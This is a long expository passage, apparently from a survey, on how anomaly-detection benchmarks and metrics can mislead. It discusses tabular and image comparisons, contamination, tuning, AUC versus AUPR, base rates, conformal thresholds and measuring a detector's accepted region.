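Later papers often reuse published figures for their baselines. *HRN* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares a new one-class network with 11 baselines and takes their results from the original papers where possible. This saves computing time and avoids the risk of running a rival method badly, but it mixes results whose settings were chosen in different ways. Hu and colleagues note that the Deep SVDD paper reported the best test result over a range of values, while TQM, another baseline, used a separate validation set. For their own method, they tuned two settings on MNIST and reused the values on their other five datasets.

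Such differences are common. *A Revealing Large-Scale Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* reviews twelve popular methods and reports inconsistent choices of positive class, training-test split, and settings.

### CIFAR-10 after pretraining

Detectors trained only on images from CIFAR-10's normal class have improved slowly. The best model in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (Škvára, Franců and colleagues, 2020) had an AUC of 0.72, and Yamaç and colleagues' autoencoder scored 0.713 in 2026.

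Pretrained features raised the scores much more, up to the 92% that Wang and colleagues cite for ImageNet features. More recent detectors use the stronger DINOv2 features. *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025) reports that GeneralAD, a detector built on DINOv2, ranked second on CIFAR-10 in its experiments, behind the paper's own method.

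In 2018, the test measured how much a detector could learn about cats from pictures of cats alone. Pretrained features may already separate cats from dogs, so the score of a detector that uses them largely measures the quality of those features. The anomalies are also less novel to such a detector, because large pretraining datasets contain many dogs, aeroplanes and trucks.

*One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) found that pretrained networks whose features gave higher accuracy on ImageNet also gave better anomaly detection, with an R² of 0.91. With the same detector and image size, the AUC was 0.977 for a network with 80.1% ImageNet accuracy and 0.993 for one with 84.5%. These measurements did not use one-class CIFAR-10.

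If a new detector uses DINOv2 features and its baselines use pixels, the comparison cannot show how much of any AUC gain comes from the detector and how much from the features. Giving every detector the same features, as Xiao and Fan did with text, solves this problem.

### Large comparisons on tabular data

Researchers can test on far more datasets when the data are tables of numbers, such as medical measurements or network statistics. They usually rank the detectors on each dataset, average each detector's ranks, and run a statistical test of whether the differences could be due to chance. The table covers four large comparisons. The last three are *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms on Real-world Data* (Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes, 2024) and *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026).

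| Comparison | Detectors | Datasets | Anomalies in training? | Settings | Top detector | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Škvára and colleagues | 24 | 40 | No | Tuned with labelled anomalies, or without them | One-class SVM with labels, k-NN without | Many differences not significant |
| Han and colleagues | 14 | 57 | Yes | Defaults | CBLOF | No detector significantly better than the rest |
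| Bouman and colleagues | 33 | 52 | Yes | Average over sensible values | Extended isolation forest | Better than 14 others |
| Ding and colleagues | 14 | 2,446 | No | Average over several values; none needed for pretrained models | OutFormer | Better than all 13 others |

The detector count for Han and colleagues excludes 16 that use labels, and the count for Škvára and colleagues excludes two that they ran only on images. CBLOF groups the data into clusters and scores an input by its distance from a large cluster. OutFormer is a neural network pretrained to detect anomalies in tabular data.

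In Han and colleagues' results, CBLOF had the best average rank, but the isolation forest had the highest average AUC, at 0.726 compared with 0.717 for CBLOF. The average AUC was 0.697 for k-NN, 0.676 for the one-class SVM, 0.637 for LOF and 0.527 for Deep SVDD.

CBLOF came last of the 33 detectors in Bouman and colleagues' comparison, with an average AUC of 0.515. A version that does not weight clusters by size reached 0.740, so the two comparisons may have used different versions under the same name.

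The isolation forest's rank also varies between comparisons. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) compares a new detector, WAND, with 16 baselines on 47 of the ADBench datasets. WAND had an average AUC of 0.777, the isolation forest was second with 0.762, and LOF had 0.658. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, published the same year, the isolation forest came 12th of 14 by AUPR, behind LOF.

### Averages over unlike datasets

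Part of the disagreement comes from the kinds of anomaly in each collection. Bouman and colleagues found two groups of datasets. In the "global" group, anomalies lie in regions that are sparse by any standard. In the "local" group, they lie in regions that are sparse only compared with their surroundings, such as just outside a dense cluster. The table gives the average AUC. Values marked "about" are calculated from the other two columns.

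| Detector | All datasets | 17 local datasets | 32 global datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 0.770 | 0.646 | 0.849 |
| Isolation forest | 0.759 | 0.637 | 0.837 |
| k-NN | 0.741 | 0.737 | about 0.75 |
| One-class SVM | 0.723 | 0.573 | about 0.81 |
| LOF | 0.617 | 0.695 | about 0.58 |

The extended isolation forest ranks first overall because the collection has nearly twice as many global datasets as local ones. If it had 32 local datasets and 17 global ones, and the group averages stayed the same, k-NN would average about 0.74 overall and the extended isolation forest about 0.72.

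Bouman and colleagues found the groups by looking at which detectors did well on which datasets, so it is partly circular to then report that local detectors do well on the local group. Han and colleagues provide independent evidence. They fitted a statistical model to the normal data in each dataset and used it to generate four kinds of anomaly:

- Local anomalies come from the same model with its spread increased.
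- Global anomalies are spread evenly over a box slightly larger than the data.
- Dependency anomalies have ordinary values for each feature but lack the usual relationships between features.
- Clustered anomalies form groups far from the normal data.

| Detector | Local | Global | Dependency | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.937 | 0.923 | 0.880 | 0.472 |
| k-NN | 0.911 | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.836 |
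| Isolation forest | 0.887 | 0.997 | 0.787 | 0.969 |
| One-class SVM | 0.868 | 0.987 | 0.641 | 0.955 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.613 | 0.745 | 0.623 | 0.560 |

LOF is the best of these detectors on local anomalies but slightly worse than guessing on clustered ones. An engineer who knows which kind to expect can therefore choose a detector better from that kind's column in this table than from an overall ranking. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) similarly proposes that researchers evaluate detectors separately for different application scenarios.

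Ding and colleagues argue that the ADBench datasets contain mostly global anomalies that resemble Gaussian noise. Their indirect evidence is that three recent top-performing methods on these datasets, including k-NN, either assume such anomalies or measure distance across all features. They also point out that some of the datasets are near-duplicates, which gives the same data extra weight, and that nearly half have fewer than 20 features.

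The choice of datasets can also remove difficult anomalies. Škvára and colleagues left out anomalies that an earlier benchmarking method rated "hard" or "very hard", arguing that they are not clearly distinct from normal data. Ding and colleagues kept a real dataset only if a classifier trained with labels could separate its anomalies with an AUC of at least 0.6. These filters avoid tests that no detector could pass, but they make average scores a poor measure of how well detectors find anomalies close to normal data.

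### Contamination

In many comparisons, the training data contains unlabelled anomalies, known as contamination. Han and colleagues trained detectors on 70% of each dataset, anomalies included. Bouman and colleagues scored the same data they had trained the detectors on. In one of their datasets, on Parkinson's disease, 75% of the examples are labelled as anomalies.

Contamination can make k-NN and LOF perform much worse, as it did in Szalai and Horváth's test with a tight cluster of anomalies. Han and colleagues tested the effect more widely by including up to six copies of each anomaly. With six copies, the median AUC fell by 16% for detectors that use no labels but hardly changed for those that train with labels.

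This may help explain why LOF did better in Ding and colleagues' comparison, where all the training data were normal, but the datasets also differed. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) follows the ADBench protocol but removes anomalies from the training data, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Han and colleagues, even on the same datasets.

### Tuning

The one-class SVM shows how much settings matter. Škvára and colleagues tried up to 100 combinations of settings for each method, including different kernels, and selected the best using labelled anomalies. With this tuning, the one-class SVM had the best average rank on tabular data, at 2.9. When they restricted it to a Gaussian kernel and ν = 0.5, its rank worsened to 8.1 and its average AUC dropped by 0.06. A sigmoid kernel was best on 23 of the 40 datasets and a Gaussian kernel on 13.

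Comparisons that restrict the one-class SVM to a Gaussian kernel may therefore understate what it can do. But a user with only normal data cannot find the best kernel this way, because the selection requires labelled anomalies. For the case without labelled anomalies, Škvára and colleagues used default settings for the older methods, and k-NN came first. When they chose settings using very few anomalies, the one-class SVM often did worse than with its defaults, probably because the chosen settings suited those particular anomalies.

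Škvára and colleagues compared 12 methods on images whose anomalies differ from normal images in meaning, such as other objects in CIFAR-10. The generative network fmGAN ranked first when they used labelled anomalies to select its settings. Without those labels, it ranked last and Deep SVDD ranked first.

To choose settings for deep methods without labels, Škvára and colleagues picked the model with the lowest anomaly scores on held-out normal data. This rule is risky for Deep SVDD because a collapsed network gives normal data the lowest possible score.

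### Which class counts as normal

Most researchers who build tabular tests treat the larger class as normal, but this choice can change the results considerably, as it did for the one-class SVM in Hayashi and colleagues' tests. The number of normal classes also matters. The autoencoder in Ruff and colleagues' comparison averaged an AUC of 0.897 with one MNIST digit as normal, while Yoon and colleagues' autoencoder averaged 0.677 with nine.

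Bouman and colleagues swapped the labels on datasets where no detector had an AUC above 0.6 and some had an AUC below 0.4. If the scores stay the same, swapping the labels turns an AUC of 0.3 into 0.7. They justify this by arguing that anomalies should be more varied than normal data, and that the original labels reversed this. The swap is reasonable for a benchmark, but a user without labelled anomalies would not know that the ranking needed reversing.

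### How easily the winner changes

Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect of such choices in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*. They ran seven older or lightweight detectors on 690 of the datasets collected by Ding and colleagues, and varied which datasets they included, the settings, the random seeds and the metric. Five of the seven detectors each came first in more than 10% of the 1,016 benchmark configurations. For any of the competitive detectors, trying at most eight random configurations was enough to find one in which it won.

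Some differences persisted. CBLOF never came first, and a histogram-based detector did so only once. k-NN had the best average rank (3.37) and CBLOF the worst (4.88). A detector's rank typically varied by about 0.34 between configurations, which is large compared with the gap of 1.51 between these two averages.

The number of datasets and the choice of settings had the largest effects. Random seeds and switching between AUC and AUPR mattered little, although seeds probably matter more for neural networks than for these detectors. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, far more than most earlier comparisons used. Škvára and colleagues had already estimated that they would need another 51 datasets for the difference between the one-class SVM and a variational autoencoder to become statistically significant, if the average ranks stayed the same.

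### Do deep methods beat simple ones?

The tabular results mostly favour simple methods over neural networks trained from scratch. Deep SVDD came last of 14 methods in Han and colleagues' comparison and 27th of 33 in Bouman and colleagues'. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, LOF and k-NN had better average ranks than all four neural networks trained separately on each dataset.

Bouman and colleagues give several reasons why these tests may understate what neural networks can do. Deep SVDD was designed for images, many of the tabular datasets are small, and it is hard to find one set of network settings that suits them all. Autoencoders, which are simpler to train, did about as well as the average detector. Bouman and colleagues add that neural networks probably need much more data or tuning than a comparison on this scale allows.

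The lack of tuning is only a partial defence, since someone with only normal data would also struggle to tune. The small datasets are a stronger defence, because a company may have millions of normal records.

Pretraining is one way to avoid both problems. Ding and colleagues tested three foundation models, which are networks that are pretrained on other data and can score a new table without further training. OutFormer had the best average rank and was significantly better than every other detector. The table shows selected results, with ranks based on AUPR.

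| Detector | Type | Average rank of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Foundation model | 4.84 |
| EGMM (an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures) | Classical | 4.88 |
| TabPFN-OD | Foundation model | 5.22 |
| LOF | Classical | 6.20 |
| FoMo-0D | Foundation model | 6.20 |
| k-NN | Classical | 6.68 |
| DTE-C | Neural network trained on each dataset | 6.78 |
| One-class SVM | Classical | 8.15 |
| Isolation forest | Classical | 9.56 |

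OutFormer ranks only slightly better than EGMM on average, but it is much faster. The benchmark may favour some of the foundation models, because 800 of its datasets are artificial. Some of these are Gaussian mixtures with anomalies made by increasing the spread, and FoMo-0D was pretrained on similar data.

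## What a high AUC does not show

The AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the anomalies in the test set against the normal inputs. Suppose normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the test anomalies lie between 5 and 10. A detector that uses x as its anomaly score ranks almost every anomaly above every normal input, so its AUC rounds to 1.00. A detector that uses |x| does equally well. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the first detector accepts everything below 1.645, down to minus infinity, while the second accepts only the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. The test set has no anomalies below zero, so the AUC does not show that the first detector's accepted region is unbounded.

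A few anomalies on that side would hardly change the result. If 1% of the anomalies lay below −5, the first detector would rank them as the most normal inputs, but its AUC would still be 0.99.

### Thresholds and base rates

The AUC also involves no threshold, but a detector in use needs one. Whether its alarms are useful then depends on the base rate π, the share of inputs that are anomalies. If the detector catches a share d of anomalies and has a false alarm rate f, the share of its alarms that are real is

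precision = πd/(πd + (1 − π)f)

A detector with an AUC of 0.98 can still raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs are both Gaussian with the same spread, such a detector can catch 90% of anomalies with a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose one input in a thousand is an anomaly. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector flags 90 of the 100 anomalies and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal inputs, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

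| Share of anomalies | Precision, 5% false alarms | F1, 5% false alarms | Precision, 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 | 99.9% |
| 10% | 67% | 0.77 | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.03 | 47% |

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues that the field still doesn't clearly understand what counts as a low false alarm rate. In the example above, the rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half of the alarms to be real.

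A medical competition shows the effect on real data. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) reports on 11 teams that tried to detect early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lining of the gullet. All the teams trained ordinary classifiers on labelled images, not one-class classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies. The winner had an AUC of 0.920. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cancers, 32% of its alarms were real on the full test set, where about 12% of the images showed cancer. When the organisers resampled the test set to have 100 normal images for every cancer, which is closer to clinical practice, 3.5% of the winner's alarms were real, and no team reached 4%.

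### Comparing AUC with other measures

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of the anomalies at the false alarm rate an application requires. Suppose detector A scores half of the anomalies above all normal inputs and gives the other half scores drawn at random from the normal scores. Detector B spreads its anomaly scores evenly across the top half of the ranked normal scores. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a false alarm rate of 1%, A catches 50.5% of the anomalies and B catches 2%. At a false alarm rate of 50%, A catches 75% and B catches them all.

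The detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate shows this difference. It does not depend on the share of anomalies in the test set, but it is useful only if the chosen false alarm rate matters to the reader, and measuring it at low false alarm rates takes a lot of normal data. With 1,000 normal inputs, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means one false alarm.

Many researchers prefer the AUPR when anomalies are rare. For example, *VAE-Inf* (2026) describes the AUC as potentially misleading under severe imbalance because the abundant normal inputs may dominate it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general claim that the AUPR is better in such cases. They write both measures in terms of the false alarm rate f(t) that results from placing the threshold at the score t of a random anomaly:

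AUC = 1 − E[f(t)]

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) E[f(t)/q(t)]

Here E is the average over anomalies, and q(t) is the share of all inputs that score t or higher. The AUC weights every false alarm equally, but the AUPR divides by q(t), which is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there count more.

Suppose a detector ranks ten inputs from most to least abnormal, and the two anomalies come second and seventh. Swapping either anomaly with the normal input just above it corrects the order of one anomaly-normal pair.

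| Positions of the anomalies | AUC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 7th | 0.625 | 0.39 |
| 1st and 7th (upper mistake corrected) | 0.688 | 0.64 |
| 2nd and 6th (lower mistake corrected) | 0.688 | 0.42 |

Correcting a ranking mistake among the highest scores matters more to an analyst who has time to investigate only one alarm. Correcting one among the lower scores matters more in cancer screening, where doctors set a low threshold to miss as few cases as possible. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for screening and for comparisons with no particular use in mind. They recommend the AUPR when false alarms are expensive, as when a company selects a few molecules for costly trials. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, not on how rare the anomalies are.

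McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claim the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it. Supporters of the AUPR are right that a high AUC can give a false impression of how useful a detector's alarms will be. McDermott and colleagues reply that whether the measure identifies the better of two models is a separate question.

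The AUPR can also favour groups in which positives are common. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, and repeatedly adjusted the scores to raise the overall AUPR. The ranking improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. The effect was much milder on real datasets, where the groups differed less. Tuning one intrusion detector for two offices to raise the overall AUPR could likewise favour the office that attackers target more often.

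AUC and AUPR can rank detectors differently even in a balanced test. In a version of *OOD-RL-Bench* where guessing scores about 0.5 on both measures, one detector had a higher AUPR than another (0.556 versus 0.530) but a lower AUC (0.495 versus 0.539).

Another problem with F1 is that it depends on both the threshold and the share of anomalies in the test set. Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) show in *Anomaly Detection* how a common procedure inflates it. A researcher splits a dataset into training and test halves, then moves the anomalies from the training half to the test half to avoid wasting them. If the dataset has 900 normal inputs and 100 anomalies, the test half then has 100 anomalies instead of 50. For a detector with 90% detection and 5% false alarms, this raises F1 from 0.77 to 0.85 without any change to the detector. The AUPR also rises, but the AUC does not change systematically,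 so Fourure and colleagues recommend the AUC.

The threshold for F1 is often chosen using labels as well. *VAE-Inf* sets it so that the share of flagged inputs equals the known share of anomalies. The number of false alarms then equals the number of missed anomalies, so precision, recall and F1 are all equal. *DQS* (2025) objects that choosing thresholds with labels makes many supposedly unsupervised methods for time series supervised. *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs* (2026) lists its own use of labels to compute F1 as a limitation, because companies rarely have labels.

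### Controlling false alarms with normal data

A threshold at a high quantile of held-out normal scores, such as the 95th percentile, roughly controls the false alarm rate. Conformal methods turn this into an exact guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard version, which has three steps:

1. Score n held-out normal inputs with the trained detector.
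2. For a new input x, count how many of them score at least as high as x, and compute p(x) = (1 + count)/(n + 1).
3. Reject x if p(x) is at most α.

The probability of rejecting a new normal input is then at most α, whichever detector is used. With 999 held-out inputs and α = 0.05, the procedure rejects x if at most 49 of them score at least as high as x. With only ten held-out inputs, p(x) is never below 1/11, so the procedure rejects nothing at this α.

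The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, so the false alarm rate for a particular set can be higher. With α = 0.05, the true false alarm rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points for 999 held-out inputs and 2.2 points for 99. Bates and colleagues also derive a stricter guarantee that holds for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, but using it means catching fewer anomalies.

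Both versions assume that future normal inputs come from the same source as the held-out ones. *ConfHit* (2026) restates the formal condition for the standard version, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the held-out and new inputs does not change their joint distribution. If an office installs new software and its ordinary traffic changes, the false alarm rate can rise well above α.

Neither version limits the miss rate. A detector that gives every input a random score also satisfies the guarantee, and at α = 0.05 it misses 95% of anomalies.

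The same p-values can be used to control the share of alarms that are false, even when the base rate is unknown. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m new inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a share q of the flagged inputs are normal. However, the procedure may flag nothing. With 10,000 new inputs, ten of them anomalies, and q = 0.1, flagging ten inputs requires p-values of 0.0001 or less. This takes at least 9,999 held-out normal inputs, even if the detector ranks every anomaly first.

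Combining p-values to test a group of inputs takes more care, because the p-values all depend on the same held-out data. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new inputs as held-out ones, a standard test designed for a 5% false alarm rate gives false alarms about 20% of the time.

### Measuring the accepted region

Since the miss rate for evenly spread anomalies equals the share of space that the accepted region fills, a user can estimate it without real anomalies. Tax and Duin do this with artificial outliers:

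1. Fit the smallest sphere around the training data, and call its radius R.
2. Draw a vector with d independent standard Gaussian features, which gives a random direction.
3. Rescale it to length R·u^(1/d), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and place it at the sphere's centre. This spreads the points evenly through the sphere.
4. Repeat many times, and count the share of points that the classifier accepts.

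They choose SVDD's settings by minimising the average of this share and the share of training points that become support vectors. The second share estimates the false alarm rate.

The method fails as features are added. For images of handwritten threes, compressed to about 30 features, Tax and Duin needed 100,000 artificial outliers for a reasonable estimate. In 30 dimensions, a ball with 80% of the sphere's radius would contain about 124 of those points. A ball with 60% of the radius would probably contain none, so a classifier that accepted only that ball would appear to accept no volume.

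The estimate also does not cover anything outside the sphere. Repeating it with larger spheres can reveal an open region, because the accepted volume keeps growing instead of levelling off. But a point is less likely to land in a small closed region when the sphere is larger, so a larger sphere needs more points.

The mass-volume curve plots the volume of the accepted region against the share of normal data it contains, across all thresholds. A lower curve is better, and no curve can lie below that of the density level sets. For the standard Gaussian, the smallest region containing 95% of the data is a level set of length 3.92, while the detector that uses x as its score needs a region of infinite length to contain the same share.

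The excess-mass curve, which Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon (2015), in *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves*, introduced for ranking anomalies, puts a price u on each unit of volume:

EM(u) = the largest value, over all thresholds, of (share of normal data accepted) − u × (volume accepted)

With u = 0.05, the best region for the Gaussian runs from −2.04 to 2.04. It holds 95.8% of the data, and u times its length is 0.204, so EM is 0.958 − 0.204, or about 0.75. The detector that uses x gets an EM of zero, because any region it accepts is infinitely long.

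Goix (2016), in *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, tested whether excess-mass and mass-volume curves can replace labels when comparing detectors. He trained a one-class SVM, an isolation forest and LOF on the normal data from 12 datasets, which gave 36 pairs of detectors to compare. The detector with the better excess-mass score also had the higher AUC in 78% of the pairs, and the one with the better mass-volume score did in 75%. Guessing would be right in half of them.

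The scores failed most clearly on a dataset of diseased trees in satellite images. Both ranked the one-class SVM above LOF, but the SVM's AUC was only 0.325, against 0.698 for LOF. Goix suggests that the anomalies were not far enough into the tail of the normal data. If so, the SVM could have had the smallest accepted region and still accepted the diseased trees.

Goix estimated volumes with random points only for datasets with fewer than eight features. For larger ones, he retrained the detector on five randomly drawn features, computed the score, and averaged the scores over 50 such draws. This makes the calculation feasible, but it evaluates the training method on small sets of features rather than the detector someone would use. It also misses boundaries that are loose only when six or more features are considered together. Goix warns that researchers who test against uniform outliers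 often use too few, which makes their detectors look better than they are.

### Searching for accepted anomalies

Random points rarely land in a narrow open region, but an optimiser can move towards it. For example, the PCA detector for points on the diagonal accepts a thin infinite strip. Only about two of 10,000 random points in a square with sides of 2,000 would land in that strip. But minimising the reconstruction error, starting from (1,000, 900), leads straight to (950, 950), which the detector accepts.

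For detectors whose scores have useful gradients, the search has four steps:

1. Start from a random input far from the training data.
2. Change it slightly in the direction that lowers its anomaly score.
3. If it comes within a set distance of a training point, move it back out.
4. Repeat until the detector accepts it or the score stops falling, then try a new start.

Bouman and Heskes found their accepted images by decoding a grid of two-number codes. For larger codes, they suggest projected gradient descent. A grid with 100 values per axis has 10,000 points for two numbers and 10²⁰ for ten. Searching over codes is easier than searching over pixels, but it covers only images the decoder can produce. Many inputs share each code, so a low error for the decoded image doesn't mean the other inputs with that code also have low errors.

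A successful search proves that the detector accepts a particular input, though a person still has to check that the input is abnormal. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no accepted anomalies exist, because the optimiser may have stopped at a local minimum, and the number of possible starting points grows quickly with the number of features. An isolation forest's score is also flat between cuts, so the optimiser has no gradient to follow. Accepted regions can appear and disappear during training, so the search must use the final network and be repeated after any retraining.

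### Choosing a model without anomalies

Held-out normal data can be used to rule out classifiers that reject too many new normal inputs, but not to rank the rest by how many anomalies they miss. Choosing the classifier with the lowest average anomaly score would favour a collapsed network or an autoencoder that copies every input. A fairer method is to set all the classifiers to the same false alarm rate and choose the one whose accepted region has the smallest volume, but this assumes that anomalies are evenly spread and that the volume can be measured.

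A few labelled anomalies give direct but imprecise evidence about misses. If a detector catches eight out of ten, the standard error of its detection rate is about 13 percentage points. Choosing a detector by its AUC on these labels can also lead to the wrong boundary. Suppose the normal data follow a standard Gaussian and the labelled anomalies follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The anomaly score x then has an AUC of 0.92 and |x| has 0.86, so we would choose x, even though it accepts arbitrarily large negative values as normal.

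Glavin (2009), in *A One-Sided Classification Toolkit with Applications in the Analysis of Spectroscopy Data*, studied "unexpected" outliers, which come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. Tests with such outliers in identifying chlorinated solvents showed the drawbacks of ordinary classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selecting a one-class model with the same labels carries a similar risk. *DQS* proposes using a small labelling budget only to set the threshold, so the labels do not change the ranking the detector learned from normal data.

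Choosing a detector without labels remains an unsolved problem. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* concludes that existing selection methods provide limited benefit, and suggests choosing a detector that worked on labelled datasets with similar anomalies and data. The results on software logs support this advice. A detector that flags unfamiliar words did very well on supercomputer logs but failed on logs where the order of events matters.

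*AUCp* (2026) reports progress on a narrower version of the problem, selecting models with a pseudo-AUC computed on unlabelled validation data. Across seven datasets and four detection methods, this gave steadier results than choosing the model with the lowest reconstruction error. Unlabelled data can help because they contain some anomalies. If a share π of them are anomalies, the AUC of the whole unlabelled set against known normal data is π × AUC + (1 − π)/2, so it ranks detectors in the same order as the true AUC. With π = 0.2, true AUCs of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.58 and 0.56. With π = 0.001, the two values differ by only 0.0001, which is too little to measure in most applications.

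*Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection* (2026) uses only recordings of a machine running normally to select a model for which a single threshold works evenly across different recording conditions. This addresses a problem with thresholds but does not measure whether the model can detect a fault. The paper also cites an earlier failed attempt to select sound detectors with artificial validation data.

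### Measurements that reveal a loose boundary

A reader can judge a boundary only if the researchers report the threshold, how they chose it, and whether any labelled anomalies influenced it or the settings. They should measure the false alarm rate on fresh normal data and state the number of inputs. At a true rate of 0.1%, 10,000 normal inputs produce about ten false alarms, give or take three. They should also report the detection rate and the number of examples tested for each type of anomaly, since a detector that misses 10% of a type has a 4% chance of catching every example in a test of 30.

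Reports of the accepted volume and the search for distant accepted inputs need similar detail, including the size of the box or sphere, the number of random points or starts, and the minimum distance from the training data. The table gives these measurements for the two detectors from the start of this section, with both thresholds set for 5% false alarms.

| Measurement | Score x | Score \|x\| |
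|---|---|---|
| AUC, anomalies between 5 and 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Detection rate, same anomalies | 100% | 100% |
| Precision with one anomaly per 1,000 inputs | 2% | 2% |
| Accepted length between −10 and 10 | 11.6 | 3.9 |
| Accepted length between −1,000 and 1,000 | 1,002 | 3.9 |
| Accepted input more than 5 from the mean | yes, for example −1,000 | none |

Only the last three measurements distinguish the detectors, and none of the three requires a labelled anomaly.
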